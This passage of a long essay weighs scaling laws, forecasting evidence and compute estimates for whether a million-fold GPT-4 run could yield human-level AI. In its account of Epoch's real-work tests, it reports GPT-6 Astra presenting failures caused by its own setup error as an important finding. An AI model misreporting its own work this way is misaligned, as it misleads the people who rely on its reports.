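Farseer's last value, a loss of 0.04, cannot be true, because it would mean that almost nothing in human writing was unpredictable. The law sets no minimum loss above zero, so its predicted loss approaches zero as models grow. It must therefore fail somewhere before 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but we can't infer from this where it fails, or that Chinchilla is right at smaller amounts of compute.

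At scales that can be tested, the evidence on which of the two laws is more accurate is mixed. Li and colleagues tested Farseer on models of up to 25 billion parameters, larger than those they had fitted it to, and found an average error of 0.5%, against 2.7% for Chinchilla. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted both laws to the Farseer data using a common procedure, and the errors on the largest runs were almost the same, at 2.4% and 2.5%. Much of Farseer's advantage may therefore come from how Li and colleagues fitted it.

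Videau and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps Chinchilla's floor but raises the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power. This accounts for a bigger model and more data helping more together than separately. It cut the error on the three largest of their own training runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the Farseer data, it more than halved the error for runs with somewhat larger models or somewhat more data, but only reduced it from 2.5% to 2.3% for the largest runs.

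On a loss of 1.84, an error of 2.5% is about 0.045, more than a third of the fall in loss that the original constants predict between GPT-4 and a run with a million times its compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that Chinchilla's errors grew as it was tested on runs further above those used for the fit.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that the data constrain the curve only weakly. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this spread came from imperfect fitting, which a better search can fix, but the rest came from limits in the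 data. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

The largest fixed-budget experiments behind the Chinchilla law used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run with a million times GPT-4's compute lies almost ten orders of magnitude beyond them. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their curve bends, so extrapolating from small models gives a different forecast than extrapolating from large ones. They left the bend to later work.

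The direction of the result is fairly reliable, because any law with a floor and steadily shrinking terms must eventually give smaller falls in loss. Even Farseer gives a slightly smaller fall the second time. The size of the later fall is very uncertain, and a figure of 0.13 is best read as "probably much less than 1.0".

### What a small fall in loss could contain

Most of the tokens in the average loss are a poor test of intelligence. Some are easy to predict, like the second half of a common phrase, and some are close to random, like a stranger's surname. A few require understanding, like the last line of a long calculation, which a model can predict reliably only by doing the calculation or remembering the answer.

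Suppose a model gives the right token a one-in-a-thousand chance at such a point. Its loss on that token is about 6.9 units. A better model that is nearly certain of the right token would have almost no loss there, but if only one token in a thousand is of this kind, the average loss falls by just 0.007. A fall of 0.13 would therefore be enough to take almost 2% of all tokens from a one-in-a-thousand chance to near certainty. In a technical book, those tokens could make up most of the difficult steps.

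The improvement would not necessarily go there, because a bigger model could lower its loss by the same amount by memorising more surnames. So this reply weakens the inference from a small fall in loss to a small gain in ability, but it is not itself a reason to expect a large gain.

The record since 2023 supports at least part of the reply, that a small drop in loss need not mean a small gain in capability. The Chinchilla formula implies that loss fell by only about 0.07 between GPT-4 and the largest models of 2026. Over the same period, AI went from passing professional exams to producing proofs that specialists take seriously. Other changes in training explain much of that progress, but anyone who had used the 0.07 figure in 2023 to predict little progress would have been wrong.

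### Ord on the price of progress

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the scaling laws to argue that returns to compute are diminishing. His example is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. It shows accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. When steady gains require exponentially more resources, computer scientists normally take it as a sign of brute force, and often as a sign that the problem is intractable.

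Ord sees the same pattern in the GPT series. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. Anyone who put 70 times the resources into a school or a factory would also expect a visible improvement.

He also examines the original language-model scaling laws, which OpenAI published in 2020. Lowering the loss from 6 to 3 on that chart takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. He argues that better algorithms don't change this exponent. Even if they cut the compute needed for any given result to a third each year, the next doubling of accuracy would still take a million times as much compute as the last.

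Ord's estimate that halving the loss takes a million times more compute depends partly on how he measures accuracy. He uses the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with GPT-4's compute has a loss of 1.84 and the floor is 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve the loss again. Halving only the reducible part would take about 100 times GPT-4's compute. Even at that rate, a laboratory that paid $1 billion for one halving would pay $100 billion for the next and $10 trillion for the one after that, if the cost per operation stayed the same.

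Ord does not conclude that scaling was a mistake. In 2020 the largest models were cheap by the standards of big companies, which could spend thousands of times more. A system that could do more than half of all human work would also justify almost any expense. He accepts that AI's effects on the world may grow much faster than its test scores, and that profits might even grow faster than spending. But he denies that the scaling laws are themselves good news, calling them evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

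One reply is that value can increase in jumps. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the returns to extra computation used while answering are logarithmic, but raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. It leaves open whether such thresholds exist. The same question applies to training. If customers will pay little for a model that completes 90% of a job and a great deal for one that completes all of it, a small technical gain could justify a very large training cost.

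Ord's argument therefore bears more on whether anyone will pay for a million-fold run than on what the run would produce.

### LeCun and Marcus

Ord thinks the current method improves, but only with enormous increases in compute. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who are usually grouped with him, doubt that it leads to human-level intelligence at all.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has argued for years that text carries too little information about the physical world, and that machines will need to learn about it from richer data such as video. On this view, a language model trained with a million times GPT-4's compute would be excellent at language but still unable to do much of what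 a child or a cat can.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Models have improved on almost every test since then, so the title has proved a poor forecast of progress. But his main complaint was that neural networks are unreliable and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. He was still skeptical in September 2026, when he disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

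The mathematical results of 2026 count against the view that systems built on language models could never reason. They count less against LeCun's point about the physical world, since a proof requires no knowledge of how objects move. Neither critic offers a curve that predicts the abilities of a model trained on 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If LeCun is right, the slope of the scaling law hardly matters, because the law measures progress towards the wrong goal.

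### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In autumn 2024, newspapers reported that larger pretraining runs were no longer improving companies' models enough to justify the expense. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Observers commonly estimate that it used about ten times GPT-4's training compute, although Epoch AI's low-precision estimate is only three times.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the model was widely seen as disappointing. It quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and imagines that OpenAI regarded this as "a big disaster".

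GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier whole-number GPT release had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5. People who already believed that returns were diminishing took this as an admission that OpenAI, the company with the most experience of scaling, had tried a bigger model, disliked the result and gone back to a smaller one.

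Transformer gives two other explanations. The first is that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. You estimates that it owned about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000, probably more, for about three months. Serving customers took up a large share of the rest. The second is that training a finished model to reason brought comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, so it made sense for OpenAI to spend there until the easy gains ran out. Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead" and that it was waiting for reasoning to catch up.

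The cost explanation partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI judged that another dollar would achieve more elsewhere than in pretraining. But this could be because a better method had appeared, even if the returns to pretraining had not changed.

The Chinchilla formula suggests that returns to scale had not changed unexpectedly. It gives GPT-3 a loss of about 2.00, based on the model's published size and data. If GPT-4 used 20 tokens per parameter, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by about 0.17. Tenfold more compute after GPT-4 would lower it by 0.04, and threefold more by 0.02. The formula therefore predicted that GPT-4.5 would lower the loss by at most about a quarter as much as GPT-4 had.

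A laboratory multiplied its compute several times over and got about the improvement it should have expected, but its customers were unimpressed. This counts against both sides of the scaling debate. The customers' disappointment is not evidence that scaling laws broke, but it does show that users can find the gains small even when the laws hold.

GPT-4.5 is also only one step up in scale. A million-fold increase in compute is six tenfold steps, or between eight and nine fivefold ones, and several small improvements can add up to a large one. GPT-4.5 also suffered by comparison with reasoning models, which were becoming popular just as it was released. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good it would have been with the same later training as its rivals.

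Grok 4 is a similar case with a larger increase in scale. By most estimates it was bigger than GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but reviewers did not find it markedly better. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". In his view, the company lacked its rivals' algorithms. If he is right, Grok 4 shows that compute cannot fully replace good methods, but it is weaker evidence of how much compute adds when the methods are equally good.

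### Mythos and the return of large runs

In 2025 Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and You expected the first pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027. Both forecasts now look about right or slightly slow. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, and outside estimates for the biggest models of 2026 already exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies evidently decided that large runs were worth paying for again once they had the chips. Their decision is weak evidence about returns, since companies can be wrong, but it does weaken the case that GPT-5 marked a permanent retreat from large runs.

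Some observers treat Claude Mythos, Anthropic's family of large models from 2026, as proof that scaling up pretraining is worthwhile. They think Anthropic built several earlier Claude models by adding more and more reinforcement learning to one pretrained model, and that Mythos uses a new, much larger one. Outside estimates put its training compute near 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure Anthropic has not confirmed. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice what it charged for Claude Opus 4.6, which is consistent with a larger model.

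Mythos was certainly capable. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts the time horizon of an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

It is hard to tell how much of this to credit to pretraining. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February, and says that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. When METR tested Mythos in March, one or two months later, the trend alone would have predicted 14 to 17 hours. Mythos may have done far better than that, but we can't tell because the measurement stops at 16 hours.

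Besides increasing the model's size, Anthropic probably also used newer algorithms and training data, longer reinforcement learning, and perhaps a design in which each token uses a smaller fraction of the parameters, which lowers the loss for the same compute. A larger pretrained model may also respond better to reinforcement learning. If so, pretraining contributes to gains that only appear after reinforcement learning, and it makes little sense to divide those gains between the two phases.

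A cleaner test would be to take two pretrained models of very different sizes, measure their losses on the same text, give both the same further training and compare the results. The leading laboratories have almost certainly run smaller versions of this experiment, since they need the answer before they commit to a large run. They haven't published the results for their largest models.

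## The case that capabilities at that scale cannot be forecast

Some researchers think nobody can forecast what a model trained with a million times GPT-4's compute could do. They accept that a laboratory can forecast a model's loss, but they doubt that anyone can infer from the loss which tasks the model could do. OpenAI tried to forecast both GPT-4's loss and its capabilities, and the loss forecast was much more accurate.

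### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the run. OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted their losses with a curve that levels off at a minimum value. It measured loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast.

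OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability was more limited. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. Fitting a curve to pass rates requires small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, so OpenAI made no forecast for the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

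On one test, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but the trend reversed with GPT-4, which got nearly everything right. In this test, the model reads about someone who takes a bad bet and happens to win, and has to judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered four orders of magnitude of compute. A run with a million times GPT-4's compute would be about 15,000 times larger than the largest runs of 2026, or 4.2 orders of magnitude, which is only slightly more. But OpenAI had a family of small, recent runs that used the same method as GPT-4. To repeat the loss forecast for a run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a laboratory would need a family of runs of up to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about one and a half times the largest attributed to 2026. OpenAI's coding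 forecast covered only three orders of magnitude, so repeating it would take runs of up to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The laboratory would also have to keep its methods and data the same until the big run, which no leading laboratory has done for long.

### Emergent abilities

The dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit additions right, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters,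 did clearly better.

If abilities do arrive this way, any number of them could appear within the four untested orders of magnitude, and researchers could not predict them from any measurement of today's models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps come from how the tests are scored. Under the usual rule, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right scores zero, the same as a model that outputs nonsense. When the researchers counted wrong characters instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by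 choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This is a good reply to the claim that abilities appear without warning. Someone who had tracked the right measure in 2020 could have predicted that models would learn arithmetic. But a forecaster has to know in advance which measure will improve smoothly, and for many tasks no such measure exists. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of attempts to predict large models from small ones, concludes that choosing metrics carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all.

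Scores on multiple-choice tests remain hard to predict. A later paper by Schaeffer and others, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), traces this to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 30%. It scores a point if the most probable wrong option has 25%, and nothing if that option has 35%. To predict the score, a forecaster who can predict the 30% must also predict how the model will divide the rest among the wrong options.

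### A task with a hundred steps

Gradual improvement can produce a sudden change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes in 90%.

The table below assumes, for illustration, that a model trained with GPT-4's compute gets 5% of steps wrong and that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate.

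| Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 | Errors per step | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 73% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 86% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.08% | 92% | 46% |

The values in the second column change gradually. But someone who tested only whole 1,000-step tasks would see almost no progress for three orders of magnitude and might reasonably conclude that scaling did not help.

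The final row also depends on how fast errors fall. If each tenfold increase in compute removed 30% of errors instead of half, the million-fold model would still get 0.6% of steps wrong. It would finish 55% of the 100-step tasks and only 0.3% of the 1,000-step ones. After the first tenfold increase, the error rates under the two assumptions differ by one percentage point, which researchers could easily miss with a noisy test.

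All this assumes that the forecaster knows the number of steps and can measure the errors. Real jobs rarely come divided into steps, and workers can often notice and correct their mistakes. If a model with 95% accuracy on each step learned to catch and fix nine of every ten mistakes, its effective accuracy would rise to 99.5%. Its success rate on 100-step tasks would then be 61%, whereas a forecast based on the original 95% would have predicted 0.6%.

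### Tests of downstream prediction

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pools existing data on models of different sizes to test how well the loss predicts performance on particular tasks. In only 39% of cases did task performance, after a simple mathematical transformation, follow a straight line closely enough to extend to larger models. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could also change the trend completely.

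Among the tasks that don't follow a line, some stop improving with scale, some get worse, and some get worse before they get better. A task's results over the tested range don't show which of these patterns it will follow in a million-fold run. A flat line could be a permanent plateau, or it could come before a rise, as in the first three rows of the 1,000-step column.

Forecasters often work in two stages, from compute to loss and then from loss to task performance, so errors in the first stage carry into the second. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can also differ widely in performance, because post-training brings out abilities that pretraining left unused. Training on the test tasks or similar ones can also make scores look more predictable than the underlying ability is.

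The best evidence against pessimism about forecasting comes from methods that don't rely on simple formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict how other models' scores will develop. It uses a model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens, because averaging the losses hides information. On 66 tasks its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen in training.

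An error of two points is impressive, and it suggests that part of the unreliability Lourie and colleagues found comes from fitting a straight line to every task. But the predictor was trained on published open-source models, none of which are at the scale in question. It also extrapolates from earlier accuracy, so it has nothing to work from on a task where every existing model scores zero.

According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. Loss forecasts would be much more useful for predicting capabilities if this held up to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but a run of that size could not use the same data as today's models, because there isn't enough public human writing.

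### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI published a much longer record of its own losses in November 2026, measured on a fixed sample of its internal code and reported as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matched some of these losses with the abilities that appeared at each level. The third column of the table converts each loss into an equivalent number of equally likely tokens, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

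| Model or level | Loss | Equally likely tokens | Abilities, according to Pachocki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Not yet reported | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

On this measure, the number of tokens a model is choosing among fell only from 2.5, for a model that could pass professional exams, to 2.1, for one that produced new mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

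Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That may well be true of predictions based on loss, but it is less fair to forecasting in general. In 2023, Steinhardt predicted superhuman mathematics and hacking for a given year and compute budget, and both forecasts were too cautious.

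Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing the abilities, which anyone can do with any steadily changing number. His company also has an interest in the idea that pretraining its models yields powerful surprises. One fact counts against that idea: the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Reasoning models arrived in those years, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress must have come from later stages of training and from longer thinking. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted that progress. Pachocki lists this as a weakness of the measure, since step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss.

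The same figures also weaken the claim that loss is easy to forecast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Over the nine months from February to November, the first line, if extended, would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, while the second gives 0.12.

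This is consistent with the success with GPT-4, because a scaling law predicts what more compute will do for a known method. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the research. A million-fold run is years away and would use methods that don't exist yet, so forecasting its loss is more like the forecast that failed in 2026 than the one OpenAI got right in 2023.

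The acceleration may not be real. According to thezvi, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and the published figures may not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. thezvi doubts that Ord is right but doesn't rule it out. If the new rate is real and continues, OpenAI will go from 0.76 to 0.69 in five to six months, and anyone can then check whether anything surprising appears at 0.69.

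Nobody knows the minimum loss for this code either. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly near the minimum, while each small reduction brings a larger increase in intelligence. That is the opposite of the usual reading of diminishing returns, and he offers no measurement to support it. A forecaster would have to choose between the two readings before predicting what a model with a loss close to the minimum could do.

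### Tests that run out

Even a reliable forecasting method needs a scale for measuring capabilities. Models keep reaching the top of the scales in use with far less than a million times GPT-4's compute.

METR designed its time horizons to stay useful for longer than ordinary tests. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and plots a curve of the model's success rate against how long the tasks took people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. This combines unrelated scores into one quantity that people can understand and that has no obvious maximum.

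In practice, the longest time horizon that can be measured is the length of the longest tasks. Once a model succeeds at most of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is at or beyond the longest length tested, so the estimate depends on a handful of results. This is why there is a 16-hour limit, which Mythos reached. Estimates below that limit still depend on the choice of statistical model. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

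METR can add longer tasks, but people have to complete them first. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will rise from 16 hours to a working month in a little over a year, and to a working year in a little over two. Measuring a one-year horizon in the same way, with three people attempting each of 50 tasks, would take 150 years of skilled labour, and the models' horizons would have grown further by the time those people finished.

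Models reach the maximum score on ordinary benchmarks faster. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5% to nearly full marks in 14 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Researchers can raise the difficulty, but scores on the harder version don't continue the earlier trend line.

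Many benchmarks also contain errors, which cap scores below 100% at a level nobody knows in advance. In the same issue, Epoch announced new verdicts on four benchmarks, grading one as verified and three as flawed. It had too little information to judge four others. A model that gets a top score on a flawed test may have mastered the subject or may have learned the test's errors.

### Work that has to be finished

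Tests of real work provide some of the most useful evidence, because an employer or client has to decide whether to accept the result. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in the October 2026 round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still count every task as a failure, because a manager would have rejected each submission or sent it back for revision.

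Some of the mistakes were large. Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style for graphics but produced a cluttered chart that communicated little. In general, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

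The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index.

A handful of tasks at one research institute is a small sample, but other tests have had similar results. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, consists of projects that would take people several weeks, with the information spread over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Stronger models' failures were harder to notice than those of weaker models. They satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that only someone who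 had combined several sources would catch.

These results make the work of Schaeffer and his colleagues less reassuring to forecasters. All-or-nothing scoring may hide gradual progress, but clients and managers also judge work that way. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each one will complete the task about 1% of the time, and a model with a 95% chance will complete it 60% of the time. An employer would therefore see the system go from useless to useful over a fairly short stretch of steady improvement.

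Epoch has already seen this happen with one task, making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. They expect more tasks to follow, but don't say in what order or when.

Completion rates can rise quickly as well. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI's work on freelance projects, in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score has risen from 2.5% at release to 15.8%. The first score was a poor guide to what later AI systems could do, and it is hard to say how much further the score will rise, or how soon.

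In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much of a professional's job is working out what the task is, so even a perfect score would not show that AI could do the whole job.

### The record of expert forecasters

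Capabilities have been hard to foresee, even for people who study AI or forecast for a living. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave about a 9% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, gave about a 2% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

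The institute has found the same bias in more recent work. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), recent benchmark results suggest that the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Experts have also overestimated AI, usually its practical usefulness. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by about a fifth. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the effect, and both groups predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by nearly 40%.

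A forecaster could try to correct for these errors by expecting faster progress on tests and slower progress in offices, which seems sensible for the next year or two. But all these forecasts looked only a few years ahead and covered at most a couple of orders of magnitude of compute, and the experts still missed by a wide margin. Simple extrapolation by Steinhardt and Aschenbrenner was more accurate than the panels on several technical questions, but it depended on choosing the right trend, and a reader in 2023 could not have known which extrapolator to believe.

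### The smooth index

Forecasters can reply that this unpredictability concerns single tasks and disappears in an average over many. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. The best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. It seems unreasonable not to extend a trend that steady.

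But the index's growth rate has changed before. Models that don't reason have improved by only 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster. To check whether such changes are real, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed acceleration. Someone extending the index's trend at the start of 2024 would have forecast roughly half the progress that followed.

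The trend may be changing again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe this score as above the trend for reasoning models, but add that it is only one data point.

Performance on individual tasks is also hard to predict from a steadily rising average. Suppose an index covers 100 tasks, and each month one of them goes from impossible to solved overnight. The index would rise by exactly one point a month, but its graph would not show which task will be solved next.

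There is fairly good evidence that AI doesn't improve at most work in sudden jumps. Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026), at MIT's FutureTech group, tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations, and collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who do those jobs. They found little sign of "crashing waves", their term for sudden surges on small sets of tasks, and substantial evidence of a "rising tide", meaning continuous improvement across many tasks at once. This is the best reason I know of to expect few sudden changes in ordinary office work. However, the study used tasks that today's models can at least attempt, so it can't show how abilities that no model yet has will emerge.

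The index can also be a poor guide to performance on tasks that already exist. Epoch calculates a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, meaning that it ranks higher on the index, where they are about three points apart. But both scored 65% on Epoch's own office tasks. The tie could be luck, since there were so few tasks. Still, an employer choosing between the models would have learned very little from the index, even though both were available to test.

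Extending the index to a million-fold run is harder, because nobody has a model to test. Six more years at 14 points a year would take the record from 174 to 258. Epoch could confidently predict that a model with that score would beat every 2026 model on almost any benchmark those models have not already mastered. But it could not predict whether the model could run a laboratory or would still mistake its own setup errors for discoveries, because no model has scored near 258 and nobody has tied a task to that score.

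## How much compute human-level AI might need

Researchers have tried to estimate the training compute needed for human-level AI from the workings of the brain, from the statistics of text, and by imagining what engineers could build with almost unlimited compute. Their central estimates range from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so it is unclear whether a million times GPT-4's compute, about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, would be enough. Most of the estimates also assume the algorithms of a particular year, usually 2020, and need adjusting for later algorithms before they apply to a training run in the 2030s.

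### Biological anchors

The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to *grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her work, TAI (transformative AI) means a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were running.

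Cotra treats the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and uses the brain's computation to estimate how much compute it would take to build something similar. She estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Because AI designs in 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain, she assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second's worth of human experience. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then uses a scaling law to estimate how many data points are needed to train it.

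The size of a data point matters a great deal. Cotra's "horizon length" is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second may be enough. For running a company, it could take years. The training compute is then:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

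With a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of Ajeya Cotra's "short" range, the training compute is 10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 32 seconds × about 3 × 10¹³ data points, or 10³¹ FLOP. (The number of data points is inferred from her result.) Her medium horizon of about nine hours gives a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and her long horizon of about a year gives 10³⁸.

Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and one of her examples shows why. If the shortest skills take up 80% of the training data, the next shortest take up 80% of what remains, and so on up to skills that play out over decades, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and the compute needed rises about 150,000-fold. Nobody knew in 2020 which share was closer to the truth.

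Her other three hypotheses use different biological quantities:

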